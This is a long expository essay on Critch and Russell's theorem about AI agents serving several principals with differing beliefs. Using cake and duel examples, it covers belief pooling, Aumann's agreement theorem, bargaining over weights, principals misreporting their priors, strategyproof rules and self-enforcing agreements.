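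The robot's probabilities for these pairs are the four numbers in the table above. It gives a probability of 0.45 to "Alice's utility counts and the cake is red" and 0.05 to "Bob's utility counts and the cake is red", so its probability for red is 0.5, the average of Alice's and Bob's. A robot that merged their beliefs would also put red at 0.5, but it would give each of the four pairs a probability of 0.25. Only the first robot treats the colour as evidence of whose utility counts.

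The impossibility theorems with a fixed value for each prize don't allow such a link. If we leave out the coin and describe the robot only by what it does with the cakes, it prefers to give a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob, although neither of them cares about the colour. This violates Savage's theory, which requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that Chambers and Hayashi (2006) traced the conflict to this requirement. They showed that full respect for unanimity conflicts with it even if the group doesn't maximise expected utility, and that the group can respect unanimity if its utilities may depend on the state.

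If utilities can depend on the cake's color, the robot can be described as having a single belief. For example, it could assign red a 50% probability and value outcomes at 0.9 times Alice's utility plus 0.1 times Bob's if the cake is red, and at 0.1 times Alice's plus 0.9 times Bob's if it is green. It would then carry out the bet. But it would behave the same way if it assigned red an 80% probability, with the red utilities scaled down and the green ones scaled up to compensate. The single belief is therefore arbitrary, and the information about Alice's and Bob's beliefs is contained in the utilities.

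Principals who insist on full ex ante Pareto optimality thus have to give up something else. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) describes how Yves Sprumont keeps the full Pareto condition and accepts that the group's decisions no longer fit Savage's theory. Other economists have kept Savage's theory and weakened the Pareto condition. In 2004, for example, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restricted the condition to cases where the relevant beliefs agree, and from it derived averaged beliefs and summed utilities.

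### Two ways to pool beliefs

Principals who still want a merged belief must decide how to calculate it. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of their probabilities. *Geometric pooling* raises each principal's probability for a state to the power of that principal's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to sum to one across states. For two principals with equal weights, the product before rescaling is the square root of their probabilities multiplied together.

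Dietrich compares the two methods in a story adapted from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. The first will win if he is the stronger man, and the second will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second is better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second gentleman | 15% | 15% | 70% |
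| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Geometric pool | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% |

Both gentlemen assign a utility of 1 to winning and 0 to not duelling, but the first assigns −5 to losing and the second assigns 0. By their own beliefs, the first expects a utility of 0.10 from a duel and the second expects 0.85, so both want to fight. If their group averages their utilities, a win for the first is worth 0.5 and a win for the second is worth −2. The duel then has an expected utility of −0.75 with linear pooling and −0.74 with geometric pooling, so the group refuses it either way. Both methods violate ex ante Pareto optimality, as the impossibility theorems imply.

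### Pooling before or after the news

The methods differ in what happens when the gentlemen learn something. Suppose they discover that the second has no better weapon. The first is now 94% sure that he is stronger, and the second gives each man an even chance. The group can pool these new beliefs, or it can update the belief it pooled earlier:

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Duel scores |
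|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, pooled again after the news | 72% | 28% | −0.19 |
| Linear, earlier pool updated by Bayes' rule | 83% | 17% | 0.08 |
| Geometric, in either order | 80% | 20% | 0.01 |

With linear pooling, a group accepts the duel if it averages its members' beliefs before updating on the news, but refuses if it averages them afterward. A group could therefore plan to fight if there turned out to be no better weapon, then abandon the plan on learning that there was none, only because it had recalculated the average.

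The two answers differ because the gentlemen didn't predict the news equally well. The first had given it a probability of 90% and the second had given it 30%. Updating the earlier average by Bayes' rule is the same as averaging the new beliefs with weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.3, or 75% and 25%:

0.75 × 94.4% + 0.25 × 50% = 83.3%

Linear pooling gives the same answer whether the group pools beliefs before or after updating on evidence, if the weights on beliefs change with each person's record of prediction, as the current weights in the earlier sections do. Averaging again at the starting weights ignores that record. Even with changing weights on beliefs, the group would still violate ex ante Pareto optimality, because its weights on the gentlemen's utilities would stay at one half each.

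Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the gentlemen update before or after pooling. To update, each gentleman sets the probability of the ruled-out state to zero and divides his other probabilities by the probability he had given to the news. The geometric pool multiplies the gentlemen's probabilities together, so these divisors scale every remaining state equally and cancel when the pool is rescaled. In an average, each gentleman's divisor affects only his own term, so the order can change the answer.

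Statisticians have studied this property since the 1960s under the name *external Bayesianity*. Dietrich proves that geometric pooling is the only continuous method that has it and also adopts any belief that everyone shares. The proof requires at least one state that nobody has ruled out, and it does not cover problems with exactly two states, such as the cake. In that problem, the robot learns only the colour, which makes everyone certain, so every reasonable method gives the same answer in either order.

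Dietrich also proves a version for whole preferences. If the group maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, responds continuously to its members and respects their unanimous indifference when they share all their beliefs, it must pool beliefs geometrically and add up utilities.

Geometric pooling also has a drawback, which is that its result can depend on how the possibilities are divided into states. Suppose one expert gives three states probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Both put the first state at 50%, but the geometric pool puts it at 56%, because it lowers the probabilities of the states on which they disagree. If we treat the second and third states as one, the experts agree and the pool puts the first state at 50%. A linear pool puts it at 50% in both cases. Dietrich replies that people's probabilities tend to shift when the possibilities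 are divided differently, so linear pooling isn't fully stable in practice either.

There is also reason to doubt that pooling before updating should give the same result as pooling afterwards. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines two experts on a disease. The first gives a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, and the second is certain of a severe outbreak. When both learn that there is an outbreak, the first becomes certain that it is mild, and the second remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these updated opinions might reasonably give each a probability of one half, but the earlier forecasts are a reason to trust the first expert less. Averaging those forecasts equally and then updating by Bayes' rule gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 9%. Geometric pooling gives no answer, because no possibility has a positive probability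 from both experts.

Yang therefore requires the order not to matter only when the experts agree beforehand on the probability of every state that the news rules out. They then also agree on how likely the news was, so it reveals nothing about who predicts better. This weaker requirement leads to linear pooling under some further conditions, including that the decision-maker respects the experts' unanimous advice and satisfies one of Savage's axioms. Yang finds that if the order must never matter, the decision-maker has to follow a single expert.

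Pivato and Tchouante object to settling such questions together with the weights on people's utilities. They see choosing a merged belief as a problem about knowledge and weighting utilities as an ethical problem, and they think the same theorem need not solve both. Different ways of pooling beliefs may suit different situations. For example, a council that relies on two flood forecasters can give more weight to the forecast from the one with the better record without giving more weight to that forecaster's interests. A Pareto-optimal agent can't do this when the forecasters are its principals, because the likelihood ratio that favours a principal's forecast also raises the weight on that principal's utility.

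## Can the principals' disagreement survive full discussion?

Alice and Bob could talk before they give the robot any instructions. If Bob is 90% sure that the cake will be green, he may have seen something that Alice hasn't, and she might change her mind. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that the principals have already had this conversation. In his first paper, Critch assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and no longer wants to revise their own view, and he calls this assumption critical. But people who started with the same beliefs can't still disagree at that point.

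### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. A fact is *common knowledge* between Alice and Bob if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

Aumann's prior, which we can call the *original prior*, is what a person believed before receiving any private information. Critch and Russell's prior is what a principal believes later, when the principals choose the policy and already have a lifetime of experience.

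Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice puts the chance of red at 90% and Bob puts it at 10%. In every situation consistent with their common knowledge, including those that Alice or Bob can rule out from what they have seen, Alice would say 90%, or her figure wouldn't be common knowledge. Her average probability over all these situations is therefore also 90%, which is what someone with her prior would believe if they knew only what is common knowledge. By the same reasoning, the average for Bob is 10%. If Alice and Bob had the same prior, the two averages would be equal, so this disagreement couldn't be common knowledge.

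Two people can each know the other's probability and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, there are four equally likely states, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the true state is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob can't rule out state 3, in which Alice wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

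This disagreement ends if Alice and Bob announce their probabilities in turn. When Bob announces 1/3, Alice learns that he has ruled out state 4, but she still says 1/2. If the state were 3, she would now say 0, so Bob learns from her answer that the state is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

Aumann also describes two people who start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and who each toss it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they compare figures, both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough for them to agree, because 1/3 could come from a single tail or from one head and three tails. The theorem implies that they will keep revising until their figures match.

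### Why nobody bets on information alone

The same averaging rules out the bet on the cake. Whatever the colour, the bet gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 30, while the even split gives them 40, or 20 each. Suppose they have the same original prior, and it is common knowledge that each expects more than 20 from the bet. Then each person's average utility from the bet, over the situations that fit their common knowledge, is also more than 20. Their average total would therefore be more than 40, which is impossible because the total is always 30.

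Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version for traders. In their example, the first trader wins a dollar from the second if an event happens, and pays a dollar if it doesn't. Both accept these probabilities:

| Signal | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

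The first trader can't tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the signal is 3, the first trader thinks the event has a 2/3 chance, the second thinks it has a 1/3 chance, and both want to bet.

They stop wanting to bet once each considers why the other would accept. The second trader would refuse at signal 1, where the event is likely. So if the first trader sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for the first. The first trader therefore refuses at "1 or 2", and also at 5. The second trader can work out that at "4 or 5" the first would accept only at 4, where the second would probably lose, so the second refuses there. Both would accept only at signal 3. The bet is then exactly fair, and even a slight dislike of risk would make them decline it.

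Milgrom and Stokey allow traders to have different priors about the event itself, as long as they agree on how to interpret signals and have already made all the trades that their disagreement made attractive. Alice and Bob are in this position after choosing a Pareto-optimal policy. If Bob then gets a private tip about the colour, and both agree on how reliable such tips are, it can't become common knowledge that both would gain by replacing the policy. The policy already includes the bets that come from their different priors, and the tip gives them no reason to make a new bet.

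### Two ways to reach 90% against 10%

Alice and Bob might disagree because they have seen different things. Suppose both originally thought red and green equally likely, and each then saw an independent signal that is right 90% of the time. Alice's signal pointed to red and Bob's to green. Alice's evidence multiplies the odds of red by 9 and Bob's divides them by 9, so the combined odds are even. After they share this evidence, each expects 15 from the bet and 20 from the split.

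Or they might have seen nothing, with Alice's prior at 90% red and Bob's at 90% green. They have no evidence to combine, so Alice learns nothing about the cake from Bob's opinion, and each still expects 27 from the bet.

Disagreements can also have both sources. Suppose Alice originally thought red three times as likely as green, Bob thought the opposite, and each saw a signal, right 75% of the time, that pointed to their own colour. Each is 90% sure before they talk. Talking cancels the signals and leaves the priors:

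| Source of the disagreement | Chance of red before talking (Alice, Bob) | Chance of red after talking (Alice, Bob) | Each then expects from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private signals | 90%, 10% | 50%, 50% | 15 |
| Signals and priors | 90%, 10% | 75%, 25% | 22.5 |
| Priors | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 27 |

If Alice and Bob disagree only because they have seen different signals, full discussion will bring them to the same beliefs, and the robot can use fixed weights. If they never talk, the robot may settle a bet that both would have turned down had they shared their signals.

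In practice it can be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from different priors. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, describe a sign to look for. John and Mary have glimpsed a speeding car, and John thinks it is six years old while Mary thinks it is three. If they have the same original prior and make full use of each other's opinions, Mary's best guess at John's next estimate should be her own current estimate. Real people can usually make a better guess, because they know the other person's estimate will stay on the same side of their own. This suggests either that John and Mary have different priors or that John isn't taking Mary's opinion seriously enough, but it doesn't show which.

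### Should people have the same original prior?

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports fixed weights, also gave his name to the view that people should have the same priors. According to Aumann, Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Cowen and Hanson illustrate the appeal of this view with jurors. It would be disturbing if two honest jurors reached different verdicts because of personal traits unrelated to the evidence.

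Aumann saw that his own theorem might count against this doctrine, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He thought the evidence was inconclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. Both are personal in Savage's theory and in Critch and Russell's theorem. However, evidence can count against a probability, as a long run of tails does against an expectation of heads, while no observation counts against a utility such as a taste for bananas.

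Critch and Russell's theorem is a definite prediction that doesn't rely on a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting some economists' worry that a model without a common prior would allow any outcome and so predict nothing.

Cowen and Hanson mention that we could keep common priors by convention, because state-dependent utilities can make up for a change in anyone's prior, as they did for the robot. We would then describe Alice as thinking red and green equally likely but caring nine times as much about red cake as about green. She would have just as much reason to bet under this description.

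The opposite extreme is to say that every prior is rational, which makes almost any belief rational. Few people accept this even for one person's beliefs. If someone's opinions change between morning and evening for no reason, we call the change a mistake.

Cowen and Hanson therefore ask whether people who disagree live up to their own standards. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break the rules of reasoning that they expect others to follow. They suspect the cause is a prior that makes each person think they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. We readily criticise such self-flattery in others. Together with chance influences on people's beliefs, it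 could produce endless disagreements. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, usually through self-deception. The surveys are good evidence that people overrate themselves, but weaker evidence that this causes their disagreements about other things.

If Alice and Bob are each 90% sure only because they trust their own hunches, a Pareto-optimal robot still settles their bet, because it doesn't examine where their beliefs came from.

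Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks people to consider the origins of their own priors. Whatever gave Alice her original prior, perhaps her genes or her upbringing, might have given her Bob's instead. She can ask what she would believe about the cake if she didn't yet know which prior she had. Hanson calls this more basic belief a *pre-prior*. It must become 90% when she learns that she got her own prior, and 10% when she learns that she got Bob's. This is possible only if which prior she got is evidence about the colour. If Alice thinks her upbringing had nothing to do with the cake, she can't consistently keep her 90%.

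Under Hanson's argument, Alice and Bob can disagree only if they also disagree about where their priors came from. Perhaps each thinks their own upbringing made them a better judge of cakes. The argument also depends on people having coherent beliefs about priors they might have had. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistencies of Beliefs*, doubt that a stage before all private information makes sense, and interpret a prior as a way of aggregating beliefs. Their doubt concerns original priors, whereas principals choose a policy at a real moment, when they certainly hold some beliefs.

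### Why Critch expects people to go on disagreeing

In an interview with Critch, the podcast host Daniel Filan raised Aumann's theorem and asked whether it isn't crazy for two people to keep disagreeing. Critch replied that both of Aumann's main assumptions are badly wrong about real people. People get their priors from their genes and culture, before they have met many people from elsewhere, so their priors are unlikely to match.

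Critch also doubts that people ever have common knowledge of their disagreements. Two people might argue about privacy from AI systems until they find that one expects people to end up distressed without privacy and the other doesn't. They stop there, satisfied, without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed". In Critch's experience, when a disagreement seems to persist, talking longer always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information.

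Small doubts of this sort wouldn't let a large disagreement survive. Cowen and Hanson explain that if John and Mary see only a small chance that they have misunderstood each other, their estimates can differ only by a proportionately small amount. But Critch thinks the doubts are large. He told Filan that real people score 0.3, not 0.99, on a scale where the theorem requires 1. He didn't say how to measure this.

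Critch's doubts about common knowledge also affect his own theorem. If further discussion always reveals another misunderstanding, the principals never reach the settled beliefs he assumes they have. The formula still works with whatever beliefs they hold when they stop, but the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal only by beliefs that further discussion might have changed. In a footnote to his first paper, Critch slightly weakens the requirement, so that the principals need only have a persistent disagreement that the machine can't mediate. He leaves it to future work to help them reach common knowledge or to do without it.

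Filan suggested that discussion might change people's priors, if they learn better ways of reasoning. Critch agreed that people change their minds by thinking, without any new observations. A Bayesian agent can't do this, which Critch considers a major shortcoming of the framework.

### Paying for information with weight

If Bob knows something useful, Alice may be willing to give up some control of the robot to learn it. Critch suggests she could accept a lower starting weight in exchange. In the interview, he said he hoped for ways to help institutions that govern powerful AI systems share what they know, perhaps with a small benefit for whichever institution knew more at first.

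A variant of the cake example shows what such a trade might be worth. Suppose the cake is in one of two boxes, the robot can open only one, and Bob has seen which box it is in. The robot can cut the cake anywhere, a share *x* is worth 50*x* − 20*x*² as before, and the starting weights are equal. If Bob keeps quiet, the robot picks a box at random, and each person has an even chance of getting half the cake, for an expected value of 10. If he tells the robot, each person is certain to get half the cake, which is worth 20.

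Alice gains from hearing the secret if she gets more than 22% of the cake, which requires a weight above 0.31. Bob gains from telling it if his weight is also above 0.31. Any weight on Alice between 0.31 and 0.69 is therefore better for both than silence, and Critch's suggestion doesn't determine which they should choose. The secret is valuable because it helps the robot find the cake. With a common original prior, a tip about the colour wouldn't help the robot do anything better for both of them.

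They would also have to agree on how much weight Alice will give up before Bob speaks. Once she knows which box to open, she has no reason to give up any, and until then she has to take his word that he knows.

The robot rewards accurate priors by shifting weight towards whoever predicts better, but Bob needs a separate reward for sharing what he has seen. In the daily cakes example, suppose Bob has evidence that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, while Alice thinks it is fair. If they kept those views, 60 heads in 100 tosses would multiply Bob's weight relative to Alice's by about 7.5. But the robot can reward Bob's forecast only if the policy includes it, and Alice knows the policy. If she has the same original prior, she will adopt the forecast as soon as she works out what evidence it rests on, and the weights will stop shifting.

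In the method Critch sketches, each principal states what they would believe for every belief the other might hold. The principals then look for a *fixed point*, a pair of beliefs at which neither would change their own. Suppose Alice starts at 90% red and Bob at 10%, and each settles halfway between their own starting probability and the other's final one. The only fixed point is about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. If each instead adopts the other's belief, every shared probability from 0% to 100% is a fixed point. Critch acknowledges that having several fixed points raises many questions.

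A fixed point may also fail to reflect the evidence. If the disagreement came from two equally reliable signals, the right answer is 50%, but the halfway rule doesn't reach it. If Alice and Bob had each seen an independent signal that is right 80% of the time, and both signals pointed to red, the combined evidence would make red 94% likely, but the halfway rule would leave them at 80%. To do better, Alice has to know how much of Bob's confidence comes from evidence she hasn't counted, and Bob may have reasons not to tell her the truth about that.

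## Can the principals agree on weights, report honestly and keep to the deal?

After Alice and Bob have discussed their beliefs, they still have to choose starting weights. Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't help them choose, since even a robot that serves only Alice can satisfy it. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) describes the same gap in older work on insurance. In 1962 Karl Borch worked out the Pareto-optimal ways for insurers to share their losses. He found infinitely many, because each choice of weights gives a different one, and he left the selection to negotiation.

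### Bargaining over weights or over outcomes

Weights are awkward to negotiate because the size of a change in weight is a poor guide to its effect on expected utility. In the cake example, any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet, so she can let hers fall from 0.8 to 0.2 without losing any expected utility. If it then falls slightly further, to just below 2/11, her expected utility drops from 27 to 18, while Bob's rises by only 2.

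Weights also depend on the utility scales, as they do in Harsanyi's theorem. If Alice multiplied all her utilities by ten, equal weights would have the same effect as giving her a weight of 10/11 on her original scale, and the robot would give her all of a red cake and split a green one.

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution instead compares outcomes by how much each person gains over their *outside option*, which is what they expect to get without an agreement. (Negotiators call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) It selects the achievable outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains. If Alice multiplies her utilities by ten, every product rises tenfold and the choice stays the same.

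If neither of them gets any cake without an agreement, the bet gives a product of 27 × 27 = 729. The even split gives 400, and the policy that gives Alice all of a red cake and half of a green one gives 29 × 18 = 522. Nash's solution is therefore the bet.

Suppose Alice has another offer worth 24 to her, and Bob still has none. The product of their gains is then highest when the robot chooses at random between two policies. With 75% probability it gives Alice all of a red cake and splits a green one, and otherwise it carries out the bet. Alice expects 28.5 and Bob expects 20.25, so the product is 4.5 × 20.25, or about 91, compared with 81 for the bet alone.

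No starting weight singles out this mixture, because its two policies tie at a weight of 9/11 on Alice. Critch lists this as a limitation of his theorem, and it matters most when some of the tied policies are worse than a principal's outside option. If Alice's outside option were worth 28, a robot given only the weight of 9/11 might carry out the plain bet, which is worth 27 to her, leaving her worse off than if she had refused the deal. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the achievable region curves and each weight picks out one point.

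The weights that correspond to the Nash bargain are inversely proportional to the principals' gains, which here makes them 20.25 to 4.5, or 9/11 for Alice. But they can be calculated only once the bargain is known, so they describe the agreement rather than produce it. Demski largely accepted this criticism when a reader of *Complete Class* raised it. Another reader, who had studied how several AI systems might merge into one, reported that the theory doesn't help in choosing the weights.

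### When a false belief pays

The robot also needs to know what Alice and Bob believe. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's priors. But suppose the robot has to ask Alice and Bob for their priors and rely on their answers.

With equal starting weights and honest reports, Alice and Bob each expect 27. Suppose Bob truthfully says he is 90% sure the cake is green, but Alice claims to think red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her odds are 0.5 to 0.1, or 5 to 1, and she gets all of it. If it is green, her odds are 0.5 to 0.9, or about 0.56 to 1. The robot gives Bob the whole cake only if her odds are below 0.5 to 1, so it splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. By his, Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18.

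The lie works because Alice gains nothing from odds above 2 to 1, and an honest report would give her 9 to 1 after a red cake. By claiming to be less sure of red, she gives up some of that surplus and loses less weight after a green cake. Any claimed probability of red between 20% and 55% has the same effect.

Bob can do this too. The table shows what each really expects, with Alice first:

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50/50 |
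|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice claims 50/50** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by lying whatever the other does, but if both lie, the robot sees no disagreement and splits every cake, just as a robot with fixed equal weights would. Ties aside, no pair of claims that leads the robot to carry out the bet is stable, because at least one person could gain by claiming to be less sure.

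One reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper drew the opposite conclusion (NeurIPS, 2018). The reviewer thought that principals have an interest in supplying an accurate model because accuracy earns weight, and that this removes the problem of cheating. The argument would be right if principals wanted weight for its own sake, measured on a logarithmic scale. By Alice's real beliefs, honesty raises the natural logarithm of her odds by 1.76 on average, compared with 1.39 for the 50/50 claim, and at least as much as any other claim would. But Alice wants cake, and the 50/50 claim gets her more of it than honesty does.

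Over many decisions, a false claim hurts more the principal who makes it, though perhaps not enough to deter it. In the example with a cake every day, suppose Alice correctly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time but claims 50%, while Bob honestly says 40%. Her log-odds still rise about three quarters as fast as if she had been honest, so she eventually takes over.

Bob has some protection. If he knows what Alice really believes, as the theorem assumes, he can refuse to sign. If he can insist on an equal split, he will turn down a policy worth 18 to him even if he believes her.

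Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014), in *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games*, study the same temptation among a few financial institutions that want to share risks. The institutions agree to divide the risks as an efficient market would if everyone's stated beliefs were sincere, and then each chooses what to state. An institution states its real beliefs only if no trade could improve its position. Otherwise it tends to describe its own portfolio as worse than it believes and understate the risk in the other side's.

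When every institution misreports, they still reach an equilibrium, but they share less risk and gain less in total. Two institutions that are both almost indifferent to risk trade half as much as they would if they were honest. But an institution that tolerates risk well enough does better than it would under honest reporting, so it has no reason to want the misreporting to stop.

Principals can lie about their outside options as well as their beliefs. Critch points out that Alice may exaggerate hers to get a better deal. If she had invented her other offer worth 24, Nash's solution would still raise her expected utility from 27 to 28.5. Bluffing is risky if both do it, because no policy is worth 27.5 or more to both of them. If each claims an outside option of 27.5, the talks fail.

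### Rules that keep people honest

*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people have no reason to lie. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, apply it to groups whose members differ in both tastes and beliefs. They call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misstating either one, whatever the others say. They prove that a strategyproof rule that always chooses a policy that is Pareto optimal ex ante must be dictatorial, meaning it always picks the same person's favourite policy.

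More rules are possible if we require less than Pareto optimality. Bahel and Sprumont require only that the group choose a policy if everybody ranks it first. One rule that meets this condition can settle the bet on the cake. By default, Bob decides who gets a red cake and Alice decides who gets a green one, but they swap if both want to. Alice thinks red is likelier and Bob thinks green is, so they swap, and each expects 27. If Alice falsely said that she preferred the default, she would keep control of the colour she thinks unlikely and expect only 3.

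The drawback is that this rule never splits the cake. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their own colour, they would still swap, and each would expect 18 instead of 20. If both were 90% sure of red, Bob would refuse to swap, and Alice would expect 3. Bahel and Sprumont show that under any rule of this kind, the outcome in each state must be somebody's favourite, so the group can't settle on half a cake each when that is nobody's first choice. However large the group, the outcome in any one state depends on the preferences of at most two people.

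Swaps are also limited to states that offer the same possible outcomes, as red and green cakes do. If the reservoir manager has different outcomes to choose from after a high snow survey than after a low one, a strategyproof rule has to assign control of each case to the town or the growers in advance, regardless of their beliefs.

A rule can be strategyproof without people realising it. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, require that the worst result of being honest is at least as good as the best result of any lie. They prove that, if the group must also adopt any policy that everyone ranks first, only dictatorial rules pass. The swap fails because the theorem covers every possible taste. If Alice honestly asks to swap, at worst Bob refuses and keeps any red cake for himself, which is worth 3 to her. If she lies, at best Bob turns out to want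 her to have all the cake, which is worth 30. When everyone knows that both want the cake for themselves, it is easy to see that honesty is safe.

Bahel and Sprumont rule out payments, on the grounds that modern societies don't mix money with voting. Money can help private parties such as Alice and Bob. Ogaku extends a procedure by Federico Echenique and Matías Núñez called *price and choose*. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to both of them. Alice posts a price for each of the robot's nine policies, with the prices averaging zero, and Bob picks a policy and pays her its price. (If the price is negative, she pays him.)

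Bob's expected utility averages 16.67 over the nine policies. Alice can set each policy's price at Bob's expected utility from it minus 16.67, which leaves him with 16.67 whatever he picks. She does best if he picks the bet, because it has the highest total value, and she can make him prefer it by lowering its price by a cent. Bob then pays her about $10.33, and she ends up with about 37.33. With money available, they choose the policy with the highest total and use payments to divide the gains, so they don't need to negotiate weights.

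Going first is a large advantage, so Ogaku adds an auction for the first turn, which divides the gains over the average equally. Alice and Bob would then have 27 each. Ogaku proves that the procedure works for insurers who share a loss and disagree about probabilities. But it requires everyone to know everyone else's utilities and beliefs, so it doesn't stop people from hiding what they believe. The participants must also commit to the procedure beforehand.

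### Leaving after a loss

Suppose Alice and Bob reported honestly and agreed on equal starting weights, and the cake turns out to be red. Bob would now like to cancel the deal. He can't offer Alice anything in exchange, because the robot's plan is still Pareto-optimal at the current weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and any extra cake for him has to come from her.

A longer policy that is Pareto-optimal at the start also stays Pareto-optimal after any history to which both principals gave some probability, as long as they update by Bayes' rule. Suppose that after such a history another way to continue were better for one principal and no worse for the other. Writing it into the policy at the start would already have looked better to the first principal and no worse to the second, so the original policy would not have been Pareto-optimal.

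So Alice and Bob will never both want to renegotiate, unless one of them changes their mind in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't allow. With a fixed-weight robot that splits every cake, they would both want to add a bet before each new cake arrived. With a Pareto-optimal robot, the danger is that one of them might leave. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that people would like such a policy, since they often prefer a fairer arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

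Whether Bob leaves depends on how much he still expects to get. Desai and colleagues tracked this expectation for the losing principal in their grid world. In the daily cake example, if heads leads by ten, Bob gets nothing until the lead falls to one, which he expects to take 45 tosses on average. If only ten cakes remain, he puts his chance of getting even half of one at about 1%, so he has little reason to stay. If thousands remain and he is patient, he may stay, because he is still certain that tails will catch up. He would have more reason to leave if he had learned from the tosses that heads is more likely.

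*Stochastic Stability of Monotone Economies in Regenerative Environments* (2014) describes a well-known model by Narayana Kocherlakota of agreements that people can leave at any time. Economists have mostly applied it to farming villages. Two farmers with uncertain harvests agree that whoever has the better year will help the other. After a good harvest, a farmer may be tempted to keep everything and manage alone from then on. The agreement therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, which means that after every possible history both farmers prefer staying to leaving.

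At each level of income, both farmers would stay under a range of weights. If the ranges have a weight in common, the farmers can use it every year and share their risks fully. If not, the weights have to move towards whichever farmer would otherwise leave, by just enough to make staying worthwhile. These farmers have the same beliefs and would never change their weights if they could commit to the deal, so the threat of exit is a reason for weights to change that is separate from differences in belief.

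For Alice and Bob, the two reasons pull in opposite directions. A red cake shifts weight away from Bob, and his threat to leave shifts some of it back. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, with the same utilities for a share as before, and that either of them can walk out after seeing the colour and get something of value elsewhere. The robot must leave the loser with at least that much:

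| Value of walking out | Loser's share | Winner's share | Each expects in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 27.0 |
| 10 | 22% | 78% | 25.2 |
| 15 | 35% | 65% | 23.2 |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 20.0 |

If walking out is worth 10, Bob's current weight after a red cake can't fall below about 0.31, although the likelihood ratio alone would lower it to 0.1. If walking out is worth 20, betting is impossible and the robot might as well use fixed equal weights. Both principals would therefore gain, by their own beliefs, from making it harder to leave. In the bet about Michael Jackson, the friend who settles it can make leaving harder by holding both stakes until somebody looks up the answer.

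In the comments on *Complete Class*, Demski considers a gentler rule for people who have lost all their influence. He sees a strategic reason for it, since someone who gets no cooperation from the system has no reason to cooperate in return. But giving such people free credit would weaken everyone's incentive to bet sensibly, and if the system banned people from betting away their influence, they would tend to look for a way around the ban.

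### A coalition with no separate agent

The theorem also applies if Alice and Bob have no robot. The forum post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* proposes that the members of a coalition could agree on a joint policy and carry it out themselves. It assumes that they can solve all the problems of bargaining and commitment, and that the policy they choose is Pareto-optimal. Each member then has a weight in the coalition's decisions, and the weights follow the same rule as the robot's.

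The members are in effect betting their influence by the *Kelly criterion*, which sets stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth. A Kelly bettor gets the same results as someone who divides all their money between the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, as Alice and Bob did with their $100 each. This matches the theorem exactly only if they bet the full amount. If each held back half their money at every toss, Alice's odds after two heads would be about 1.5 to 1 instead of 2.25 to 1, and they would split a cake that goes to her under the theorem.

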